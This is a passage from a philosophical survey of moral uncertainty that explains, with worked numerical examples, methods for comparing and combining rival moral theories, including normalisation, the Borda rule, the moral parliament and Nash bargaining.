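This also weakens Hudson's argument. An agent who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only good may give some credence to a third theory, on which both are good. She can use the third theory's exchange rate between the two goods to compare the first two theories. Tarsney allows such chains of comparison as long as their exchange rates are consistent.

The footbridge agent can use the method if her deontological theory values each life saved exactly as utilitarianism does and only adds constraints. She asks how many lives would justify the push. Suppose the answer is a net 14 lives. With five people on the track, pushing saves a net four, which is 10 lives short. The table gives Push −10, so a deontological point is worth one life and k is 1. If the answer were a net 54 lives, the shortfall would be 50, k would be 5, and she should wait. She can check k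 against her figure for the pack. If k is 1, the theory should permit her to take the pack once doing so would save four people.

She can't do this with an absolute prohibition, because no number of lives would justify the push. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most obvious drawback of the approach is that it works for theories with overlapping values but helps little with a pair like utilitarianism and Kantianism.

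It can also fail for theories that look almost identical. Sepielli infers shared values from matching patterns, so that if two theories put the same ratio between the gaps separating three options, the agent may treat those gaps as equal. MacAskill and colleagues test this idea on utilitarianism and prioritarianism. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories imply that saving the two of them is twice as good as saving one, so it is tempting to set the value of the second rescue equal on both. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length:

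- If both women are 16, the second rescue is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian ones.
- If both are 64, the figures are 73 − 64 = 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is now worth about 16.5 utilitarian ones. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5 and get 18.)

The rate depends on which two lives the agent considers. Tarsney concludes that the theories must share the value itself and the grounds for it, not just a matching pattern. Even a common belief in the value of pleasure may not meet this standard. He imagines someone who thinks that only pleasure is good if moral facts exist independently of us. If they don't, this person thinks, morality consists of pursuing whatever people happen to value morally, including pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Pleasure is good on both views,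 but for such different reasons that it need not be equally good.

What the theories share doesn't have to be a quantity, either. In Tarsney's example, David is a deontologist who thinks that an absolute prohibition applies whenever an act is more likely than not to violate it. David can kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but he doesn't know whether Thomas is malevolent or an innocent man unaware of the danger he poses. David is also unsure whether killing an innocent threat is wrong. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that Thomas is innocent and, independently, a 60% chance that killing innocent threats is wrong, the chance of a violation is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This is under one half, so the prohibition doesn't apply. David reaches this conclusion without comparing stakes, by applying to his moral doubt the threshold he already used for his factual doubt.

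### One scale for every theory

MacAskill and his colleagues, and also Jennifer Carr, have suggested a bolder answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the universal scale. On this view, choiceworthiness is a single quantity, and a moral theory is a hypothesis about how much of it each option has. Utilitarianism and deontology then use the same unit even if they share no values, just as rival estimates of a mountain's height can both be in metres. In principle, this allows comparisons between any two theories that assign amounts of choiceworthiness.

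The agent can then be uncertain about the exchange rate too. Deontologies with k at 0.1 and k at 5 are different theories, and she can divide her 0.4 credence between them. The expected values change in direct proportion to k, so only its average matters. If she finds 0.1 and 5 equally likely, the average is 2.55 and she should take the pack. But if she gives even 1% of her deontological credence to a version with k at 1,000, the average is at least 10 and she should wait, however she divides the other 99%.

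The two deontologies would rank every act and every gamble the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry asks whether it makes sense to call such theories rivals and what evidence could favour one over the other. It also raises the more basic doubt that the numbers may only be a convenient way to represent how a theory ranks risky options, in which case the scale has no quantity to measure.

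If there is a universal scale, facts about amounts of choiceworthiness make one rate correct, which answers Tarsney's first question. His second question is still as hard as before. Aboodi raises a version of it in objecting that Carr gives no way to convert Singer's numbers into Ross's.

### Giving theories an equal say

An agent who can't find a rate may still want to set one fairly. Normalisation does this by rescaling the theories' numbers so that each theory has a say in proportion to its credence. Lockhart's version gives every theory the same range in the choice at hand. The best option on each theory scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others keep their relative distances:

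| Option | Utilitarianism (0.6) | Deontology (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Push | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Another version equalises the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's numbers from their mean. The agent subtracts each column's mean from its entries and divides the results by the column's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The mean and standard deviation are 2.33 and 1.70 for the utilitarian column, and −3.67 and 4.50 for the deontological column.

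| Option | Utilitarianism (0.6) | Deontology (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1.37 | 0.82 | −0.50 |
| Slow | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Push | 0.98 | −1.41 | 0.02 |

Both methods select the pack. The first amounts to setting k at 0.4 and the second to setting it at about 0.38, both well inside the middle band. These values depend only on how widely the numbers in each column are spread, so she can't use them to judge whether killing is worse than letting people die.

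Sepielli objects that Lockhart's method is arbitrary, because he sees no reason to equalise the distance from best to worst rather than the distance from best to average. MacAskill and colleagues think there is a principled reason to equalise variance. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If we treat the numbers a theory assigns to the options as the coordinates of a point, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with the same variance have the same influence.

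Giving theories equal ranges can go badly wrong. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory on which acts are either permissible or forbidden, with little in between. If the two theories have the same range over all possible options, lying is as bad according to absolutism as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is according to utilitarianism. Sophie must then tell the truth to a murderer who comes looking for her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Equalising variance instead lowers the stakes of the absolutist theory, because nearly all its options are at one extreme or the other.

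Sepielli pointed out another fault in Lockhart's method. The agent rescales the theories for every choice, so the exchange rate between the same two theories keeps changing. For example, suppose Nadia, a town councillor, has 0.6 credence that only welfare matters and 0.4 that only beauty does. She makes one choice on Monday and another on Tuesday.

| Day | Option | Welfare | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
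| Monday | Mend the clinic's boiler | 1 | 0 |
| Monday | Restore a fresco | 0 | 10 |
| Tuesday | Hire a nurse | 5 | 0 |
| Tuesday | Plant a garden | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Close a ward | −95 | 0 |

On Monday there are only two options, so under each theory one scores 1 and the other 0. The boiler wins by 0.6 to 0.4. On Tuesday the possibility of closing a ward stretches the welfare range to 100 points, which shrinks the gap in welfare scores between the nurse and the garden to 0.05. The nurse scores 0.6 overall and the garden scores (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.97. Nadia ends the week with a boiler and a garden, worth 1 in welfare and 1 in beauty. The fresco and the nurse would have been better under both theories, worth 5 in welfare and 10 in beauty.

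She could prevent this by fixing the rate once, over every possible option. But equalising ranges would then require every theory to have a best and a worst possible option, and total utilitarianism has neither, since one can always add another happy or miserable person. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord published a proposal in 2020 to equalise variance over all possible options instead. A theory without upper or lower limits can still have a variance if extreme values are rare enough.

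Calling an option "rare enough" assumes that we can say what share of all the possibilities it takes up. There are infinitely many possible options, so the proposal needs a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of options, with the full set having size 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it isn't obvious there is any principled way to choose one. If the measure gives more weight to options that involve killing, a theory with a constraint against killing will have a different variance and so a different influence on the decision.

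Partly for this reason, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise variance over the available options, as in the footbridge calculation. An agent can list roughly what she could do now, but nobody knows how an option compares with all conceivable ones. They concede that her choice between two options may then depend on which others are available. They accept that the implied rates are inconsistent because they regard the method as a way of deciding when there is no true rate. But their version also gives Nadia the boiler and the garden, and she can object to that without believing in a true rate.

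Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes another measure of say, in which each theory distributes the same total number of points among the options, with none below zero. He wants to give theories an equal say while letting some have more at stake in a given choice than others, though these aims are in tension. If the worst option on each theory gets 0, the pack wins again on the footbridge, with k at about 0.37. But the zero is as arbitrary as the unit. If she writes the deontological column as 110, 109 and 100, sharing out a fixed total in those proportions gives the three options almost equal points, and the rule selects Push. Unlike the other two methods, Leicht's method therefore needs a reason for where it puts the zero.

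Normalisation can handle theories with nothing in common, and it stops a theory from dominating merely because its numbers are huge. It does worst when theories share values, which is the case the shared-values approach handles best. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian who counts only humans with one who also counts each animal as half a human. A world with 100 people and 800 animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second, while a world with the 100 people alone is worth 100 to both. If an empty world is the only other option, giving both theories the same range from worst option to best makes a human life worth five times as much on the first theory as on the second. Someone who had just started to care about animals would have to conclude that people mattered less than she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve normalisation for theories that have no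 other basis for comparison.

### Theories that only rank

None of these methods works directly if a theory ranks the options without measuring how much better one is than another. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method, the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option it beats. The agent multiplies these points by her credence in the theory, then adds up each option's results across theories.

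One example is Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant in a murder trial is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. She can find him guilty, acquit him, or order a retrial, which would make a riot much less likely.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Guilty, retrial, innocent |
| Commonsense | 34% | Retrial, innocent, guilty |
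| Deontological | 31% | Innocent, retrial, guilty |

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, Julia should convict. The Borda rule selects a retrial, which ranks first or second on every theory. The retrial scores 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting.

Many voting theorists prefer a different kind of method, on which an option wins if it would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such methods for moral uncertainty, because raising one's credence in a theory can make the outcome worse according to that theory, which never happens under the Borda rule. In their example, a military commander has 1/16 credence in a strict theory that ranks heavily arming her soldiers above bombing a munitions factory. Under a well-known method of this kind, she should arm them. But if new arguments raise her credence in the strict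 theory to 1/4, she should bomb the factory instead.

On the footbridge, however, the Borda rule kills the man. If the agent ignores the sizes of the gaps, Push gets two points on utilitarianism and none on deontology, Slow gets one on each, and Wait gets none and two:

- Push: (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.2
- Slow: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.0
- Wait: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 2) = 0.8

Under the Borda rule, Slow would score 1.0 whatever her credences were. One of the other two options would always beat it unless she were evenly split, in which case all three would tie. A compromise can't win outright under this rule when two theories rank three options in opposite orders. That would be reasonable if she had only rankings, but her deontological theory also implies that pushing the man is ten times as bad as taking his pack. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the Borda rule ignores such information,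 and they use the rule only when the information is missing.

The result also depends on which other options are available. Suppose she could snatch the pack clumsily, hurting the man more and saving only two people. Both theories rank this just below taking the pack properly, so she has no reason to do it. But Slow beats the new option on both theories, while Push beats it only on utilitarianism. The scores become 2.0 for Slow, 1.8 for Push, 1.2 for Wait and 1.0 for the clumsy snatch, so adding the clumsy snatch changes the winner from Push to Slow, and the man lives.

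Exact duplicates can have the same effect. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a bystander can do nothing, flick a switch or push a large man, and under the Borda rule she should flick the switch. If the switch can be flicked left or right, with the same result, and she counts these as two options, then under the rule she should do nothing. Doing nothing is best on the theories that make up 60% of her credence, and it now beats three options on each of them instead of two.

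Their remedy again uses a measure, which gives each option a size. An option's score is the total size of the options it beats minus the total size of those that beat it. If the two ways of flicking the switch share the size of the original option, the scores don't change. This works for exact duplicates, but the clumsy snatch isn't an exact duplicate. Suppose the original three options are equal in size and the clumsy snatch takes half of Slow's size. Slow still wins by 0.17 to 0.13. The agent would have to make the clumsy snatch smaller to restore the original result, and it is hard to see what would justify that other than wanting that result.

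### Theories with different structures

An agent who is uncertain about morality is probably choosing between theories with different structures. Some may only rank options, others may also measure how much better one option is than another, and another may leave some options incomparable. In a 2021 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarsney argues that this structural diversity is a separate obstacle that comes before the search for an exchange rate between theories. There is no rate for converting Kantian units of value into utilitarian ones unless Kantianism has such units. A method that needs a number for every option has to invent numbers for theories that lack them. A method that uses only rankings discards the information some theories give about how much better one option is than another, and it still needs a complete ranking, which a theory with incomparable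 options doesn't provide.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the obvious way to combine theories of different kinds, in stages starting with those that provide the most information, can make an agent switch to an option because she lost confidence in a theory that favoured it. In their example, an agent has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks the options, with A first, then B, then C. She also has credence in two theories whose values can be compared with each other, 2/9 in one that values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one that values them at 0, 10 and 20. If she averages these two first, C comes out slightly ahead. The combined theory has 5/9 of her credence and outweighs the first theory, so she chooses C. If she then rejects the theory that valued A at 20 and keeps her other credences in proportion, the first theory has 4/7 of her credence and outweighs the remaining one,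 so she chooses A.

They very tentatively propose doing everything in one step. The agent assigns Borda scores to the options under theories that only rank them, rescales these scores to the same variance as the numbers from the other theories, and averages all the scores. In the example, she would then choose A both before and after changing her mind.

Tarsney found that the one-step method can fail in the same way when the agent is also unsure about non-moral facts. MacAskill and colleagues respond by treating every combination of a moral theory and a state of the world as a separate possibility and averaging over all of them. But some moral theories include a rule about risk, such as always making the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. The agent would have to average over outcomes under those theories too, even though doing so contradicts them. MacAskill and colleagues admit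 this and defend it by classing attitudes to risk as part of rationality, not morality.

The one-step method also works poorly with the simplest Kantian column for the footbridge, which is "permitted, forbidden, forbidden". Waiting beats the other two options, taking the pack and pushing the man, which tie for last. If this column replaces the deontological one at a credence of 0.4, the averages are −0.26 for Wait, −0.05 for Slow and 0.31 for Push. Under this method, she should push the man, because pushing him saves an extra life and the method treats robbing him and killing him as equally wrong, which a Kantian need not accept.

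## Reaching a compromise between theories

Some philosophers think an agent can settle a conflict between moral theories the way two neighbours settle a dispute about a fence. The neighbours don't need to work out which of them cares more about it, because each only has to decide whether the deal is better than no deal. If so, the agent on the footbridge could act on a compromise without a common scale for comparing lives saved with rights violated.

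### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested the parliamentary approach in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide. In the footbridge case, utilitarianism would have 60 of the 100 delegates and deontology 40.

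If the option with the most votes simply won, the 60 utilitarians could ignore everyone else and have the man pushed. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. Without a deal, there would be a 60% chance of Push and a 40% chance of Wait. The two groups would expect:

- Utilitarian delegates: (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 0) = 2.4
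- Deontological delegates: (0.6 × −10) + (0.4 × 0) = −6

Taking the pack is worth 3 to the first group and −1 to the second, so both do better if everyone votes for it.

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost every delegate opposed. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will follow, but then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so the agent can stipulate that they don't.

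Newberry and Ord try the method on Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would be best for her own welfare and the curry worst. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

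This verdict doesn't seem to follow from a single vote. Curry is the worst of the three dinners for the 40 delegates who count only human welfare, so any lottery among the dinners would be at least as good for them. To agree to curry, they would need something in return, such as support on another motion that matters more to them. Newberry and Ord let delegates trade votes across motions, but then the right dinner depends on what else is on the agenda.

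Newberry and Ord also argue that maximising expected choiceworthiness has trouble finding compromises. Suppose one option is worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and a compromise is worth 4 on each. No credences or exchange rate between the theories would make the compromise best in expectation. But delegates in an evenly divided parliament would also reject it, since each side expects 5 from the lottery. If the compromise were worth 7 on each theory, the delegates would accept it, and it would also have the highest expected choiceworthiness if a point were worth the same on both theories. The parliament's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need an exchange rate.

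Like My Favourite Option, the parliament can lead an agent in a circle, as happened to Ursula. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. The problem would disappear if the parliament settled every choice in the agent's life at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They add that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

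### Nash's solution

When several deals would suit everyone, the parliament needs a way to select one. Economists often use a solution that John Nash published in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Nash proved that only one solution meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list:

- **Scale invariance:** the result stays the same if someone changes the zero or the unit of a party's numbers.
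- **Pareto optimality:** no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for all the others.
- **Symmetry:** parties with the same values and the same disagreement point end up equally well off.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

For two theories, the solution is the option A that gives the largest product of gains over the disagreement point D, counting only options that leave neither theory worse off than D:

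(CW₁(A) − CW₁(D)) × (CW₂(A) − CW₂(D))

Multiplying the gains favours an even division. A deal that gives two parties 4 each has a product of 16, while one that gives them 2 and 6 has a product of 12, although both total 8.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version in which credence affects a theory's bargaining strength. They raise each gain to the power of the agent's credence in the theory, so symmetry no longer holds when her credences differ:

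(CW₁(A) − CW₁(D))^C(T₁) × (CW₂(A) − CW₂(D))^C(T₂)

How finely the agent divides her theories doesn't matter. If she splits utilitarianism into three identical parts with 0.2 credence each, their gains multiply to x^0.2 × x^0.2 × x^0.2, which equals x^0.6. Scale invariance also removes the exchange rate k from the footbridge case, since multiplying the deontological column by k multiplies every product by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. For the same reason, a theory can't dominate the decision just because its numbers are enormous.

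### What happens without an agreement

The solution depends on the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think there may be no fact about where it lies. When a union and an employer fail to agree, the disagreement point is what actually happens, such as a strike. Theories bargain only metaphorically, so no actual event settles what their disagreement point is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest choosing whichever one gives satisfactory results, and they discuss three candidates. The first is a lottery between the theories' favourite options, weighted by credence. The second is an imaginary outcome, "anti-utopia", that is as bad on each theory as that theory's worst available option. The third is doing nothing.

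If the agent on the footbridge considers only her three definite options and no lotteries between them, the results are as follows.

| If the theories don't agree | Value to utilitarianism | Value to deontology | Options both prefer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 lottery between Push and Wait | 2.4 | −6 | Slow | Slow |
| Anti-utopia | 0 | −10 | Slow | Slow |
| The agent waits | 0 | 0 | None | Wait |

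If the disagreement point is the lottery, Slow is the only acceptable deal at any credence in utilitarianism between 0.1 and 0.75, which includes the agent's whole range of 0.5 to 0.7. But if failure to agree means waiting, no deal is acceptable, because deontology ranks waiting above every other option. The agent therefore waits, and all five workmen die.

Her credences and the values in her table are the same in all three rows, so whether she saves three people depends on the choice of disagreement point. She can't defend waiting as the neutral default, because the two theories disagree about whether letting people die is any better than killing them, and a utilitarian would see no reason to give inaction a special status.

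Anti-utopia treats the theories more evenly, but it can make the choice depend on an option that nobody would take. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who is choosing among four grant applications and is unsure whether all animals matter or only humans.

| Application | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
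| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credence is evenly split between the two theories. Without the rat experiments, anti-utopia would be worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Eradicating the disease would have a product of 5 × 9 = 45, and the other two options would each have a product of 0. Including the rat experiments lowers anti-utopia to −50 on the first theory. This gives cash a product of 60 × 10 = 600, more than the 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. An application that Abdullah would never fund therefore changes which of the others he should fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring options that are worse than some alternative on one theory and no better on the other.

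The lottery has a different problem if the theories may also agree on lotteries, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model allows. Under their formula, the agent on the footbridge should take the pack with a probability of about 91% and push the man with a probability of about 9%. This happens because her credence in utilitarianism counts twice, first by making Push more likely if the theories don't agree, and again by giving utilitarian gains more weight in the formula. Under Nash's original formula, which has no exponents, she should simply take the pack.

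### Giving each theory its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a disagreement point with a clearer rationale. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, the agent imagines giving each theory's representative a share of her resources equal to her credence in that theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. If they can't agree, each spends their share on what their theory recommends. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) contains an early form of the idea.

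Their main example, Torn Up, concerns the donor choosing between deworming and soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, so she starts from a 60–40 split. If she gives *d*% of the money to deworming, the gift is worth 100 + 4*d* on that theory and 500 − 4*d* on the other, so the 60–40 split is worth 340 on the first and 260 on the second. Moving one percentage point in either direction raises the gift's value by 4 on one theory and lowers it by 4 on the other. No contract could therefore improve the gift on both theories, and the split stays at 60–40.

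The same reasoning leads George to divide his savings between bed nets and his car. It also fits what some large donors do. Open Philanthropy, which made grants for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, called its policy of dividing money among different outlooks "worldview diversification".

Simply splitting the money works badly when the theories' projects undo each other. In Procreation, another of the paper's cases, a donor has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people. She can fund a fertility initiative that leads to two more births, a contraception initiative that leads to two fewer pregnancies, or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the gift is worth:

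- Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

The table shows what each representative gets by spending its half in different ways. The utilitarian value comes first in each pair.

| | Anti-natalist half to contraception | Anti-natalist half to nets |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian half to fertility** | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| **Utilitarian half to nets** | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

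Each representative does better by funding its own initiative, whatever the other does. But if both do so, the initiatives cancel out and the donation has no net effect. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma. The representatives can escape it with a contract. Since the disagreement point is worth 0 to both, they choose the allocation that maximizes the product of their two values, which simplifies to 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)². This product is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets.

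The contract depends on the donor's credences. If she instead has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the disagreement point is worth 2 to the utilitarian representative and −2 to the anti-natalist one, so the utilitarian can hold out for more. Under Nash's formula, about 88% of the money then goes to nets and 12% to fertility.

Ord has defended similar deals between separate people, which he calls moral trade. If one person is about to fund fertility and another is about to spend the same amount on contraception, both can do more good by their own standards if they give to the malaria charity instead. Unlike a single donor, who controls both halves of her money, they have to trust each other to keep the bargain.

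Harry Lloyd, one of the paper's three authors, had earlier developed a property rights theory that also gives each moral theory a share in proportion to credence. His work helps explain why ownership is a better starting point for bargaining than a lottery over the whole gift. Suppose that returns diminish under the theory that favours deworming, so that a share *x* of the gift is worth √*x*, while under the theory that favours soup kitchens the rest is worth 1 − *x*. For the first theory, a 60% chance of the whole gift is worth the same as a guaranteed 36% share, because √0.36 = 0.6. The lottery therefore leaves that theory in a weak bargaining position, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula gives deworming only about half the money. If the theory already owns 60% of the gift, it has no reason to accept less.

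The two ownership theories differ in how they choose between contracts. Lloyd doesn't use Nash's solution, because it only works for theories that value a gamble at its average, and some theories give extra weight to the worst possible result. In his method, each representative lists its favourite among the outcomes that are efficient and acceptable to everyone, then keeps adding its next favourite until some outcome is on every list. The method uses only rankings, so it covers more theories, but like the Borda rule it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Lloyd also lets the theories own shares of the agent's working time. One theory might then trade its share of her donations for more say over her career.

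### Choices that can't be divided

The agent on the footbridge has nothing to divide between the theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a trolley is about to kill two strangers, and you can stop it only by pushing a man with a heavy backpack in front of it. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. Pushing him one-tenth of the way would not help. Even if you could save one stranger by dangling the man's legs over the track, and he survived, you would still violate his rights.

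They consider two ways to extend their theory. In the first, each representative gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to your credence in its theory, and the winner decides. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. In the trolley case, one wants to maximize the probability of pushing and the other wants to minimize it, so they have nothing to trade. There is then a 10% chance that you should push the man. One of the three authors finds this result plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

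In the second extension, the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery, but if they can't agree on one course of action, you do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This implies that you should leave the man alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues think this verdict is right, though they don't endorse either extension.

They also apply the theory to Mining Safari, where 10 giraffes are trapped in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B as the water rises. You can save all the animals in one shaft by blocking it, but those in the other will die. If you block neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries will survive. If you use half your bricks on each shaft, debris will kill them all. You are evenly split between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which it matters a quarter as much.

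| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, each representative has an even chance of deciding, which is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 20) = 15 on Singer's view and (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 5) = 7.5 on Kagan's. Both do better by agreeing to the third option, blocking neither shaft, although it is not the best option on either view. The paper values this option at 16 for Singer and 8 for Kagan, but 6 giraffes and 12 canaries come to 18 and 9. Agreeing is better with either pair of values. Dividing the bricks 50–50 would be the worst choice on both views.

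The same reasoning selects the pack on the footbridge, but bargaining theory does much worse if there is no pack. Suppose the agent can only wait or push, and has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the first extension gives a 60% chance that she should push the man, and under the second she should push him. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, pushing wins by 60 votes to 40. None of this would change if the killing had a value of −1,000 on the deontological theory instead of −10. MacAskill and Ord thought it reckless to ignore stakes in cases like this, and bargaining takes account of them only when a compromise is available.

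Sometimes a theory's representative will reject the compromise. Suppose the agent replaces her deontological theory with a Kantian one that treats taking the pack and pushing the man as equally forbidden. If its representative wants to make a forbidden act as unlikely as possible, it will prefer a 60% chance of such an act to a certain one. It will therefore reject taking the pack, which a more flexible deontologist would have accepted to save the man, and the second extension will again require the agent to push him.

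### Which choices to settle together

Bargaining can also give different results depending on how many choices the agent considers at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also donate $1 million either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a commonsense theory. In the table, the utilitarian value of each combination comes first.

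| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund work on extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Support homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one person to save two, but gives far more weight to the donation. The commonsense theory slightly favours donating to the homeless, but gives much more weight to not killing. If Jenny treats this as one choice with four options, she can follow each theory on the issue to which it gives more weight. She lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, an option worth 9 on both theories.

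If she makes the choices one at a time, no trade between the theories is possible. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, she then flips a coin for each choice, so all four combinations are equally likely and the average value is 0 under each theory. She might even kill someone and support the homeless, which has a value of −9 under both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any rule for how many choices to combine is arbitrary unless she combines all the choices of her life, which is impractical.

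Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider the plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide on a killing and a donation together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This handles the example well. It also means the right action can depend on how good someone is at planning. If Jenny could think about only one of the choices at a time, the second extension of their theory would permit all four combinations, including the one worth −9 on both theories. And if she learned about the donation only after the trolley had passed, it would be too late to trade.

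Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem when the theories share a fixed unit and agree that the two issues are independent, because the agent can add up the values choice by choice. The problem can still arise when the exchange rate comes from normalisation. Nadia, the councillor, ended up with a boiler and a garden because she rescaled her theories separately on Monday and Tuesday.

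### Compromise or best estimate

The more basic complaint is that a compromise need not be the agent's best estimate of what is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain the difference by showing that choosing the option with the largest Nash product is equivalent to choosing the one with the largest credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the theories' gains. Each extra unit of gain adds less to a logarithm than the one before, so the rule ranks moderate gains on every theory above a large gain on one and a small gain on another.

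Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this is the kind of caution people want. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or animal welfare and would like to split his money. If he has 0.6 credence in the theory that favours poverty work, and value rises in proportion to spending, the Nash solution with anti-utopia as the disagreement point gives 60% of the money to poverty. But it rates this split as no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to poverty and a 40% chance of giving everything to animal welfare, because each theory assigns the two options the same expected value. Few people who want to split their money would be just as happy with the lottery. The Moral Marketplace Theory does start by dividing the money, though its representatives would lose nothing in expectation by agreeing to the lottery instead.

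A small change to Mining Safari strengthens the complaint. Suppose 10 canaries survive instead of 12 if you block neither shaft. Blocking neither is then worth 16 on Singer's view and 8.5 on Kagan's, so it is still the only option that both representatives prefer to an even chance of deciding. But the two views differ only about the value of canaries, so you can use a giraffe's life as a common unit. You give equal credence to a canary's life being worth 1 unit and a quarter of a unit, so its expected value is 0.625. Blocking Shaft B then saves 20 × 0.625 = 12.5 units, while blocking neither saves 6 + (10 × 0.625) = 12.25, so the compromise does less good by your own estimate.

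As with the donor's split, a defender of bargaining has to explain why moral theories are entitled to a deal when rival hypotheses about how much canaries can feel are not. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote MacAskill, who wrote in 2016 that the problem of moral uncertainty is to find the best compromise between theories with competing recommendations. However, he was comparing the problem to voting. Voters are people with interests of their own, so a settlement that ignores some of them may treat them unfairly, whereas an agent who overrules a false theory wrongs nobody.

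The complaint has less force when the theories share no unit. An agent choosing between utilitarianism and a Kantian theory may have no estimate to judge the compromise against, so she needs some other way to take both seriously. The main alternative to bargaining is then normalisation. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The finished paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which of the two is better.

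## Checking the result: extreme stakes, doubt about the rule, and waiting to learn more

The agent on the footbridge maximised expected choiceworthiness and concluded that she should take the pack. Before acting, she should check whether an improbable theory could have determined the result, how much she trusts the rule, and whether she has time to learn more.

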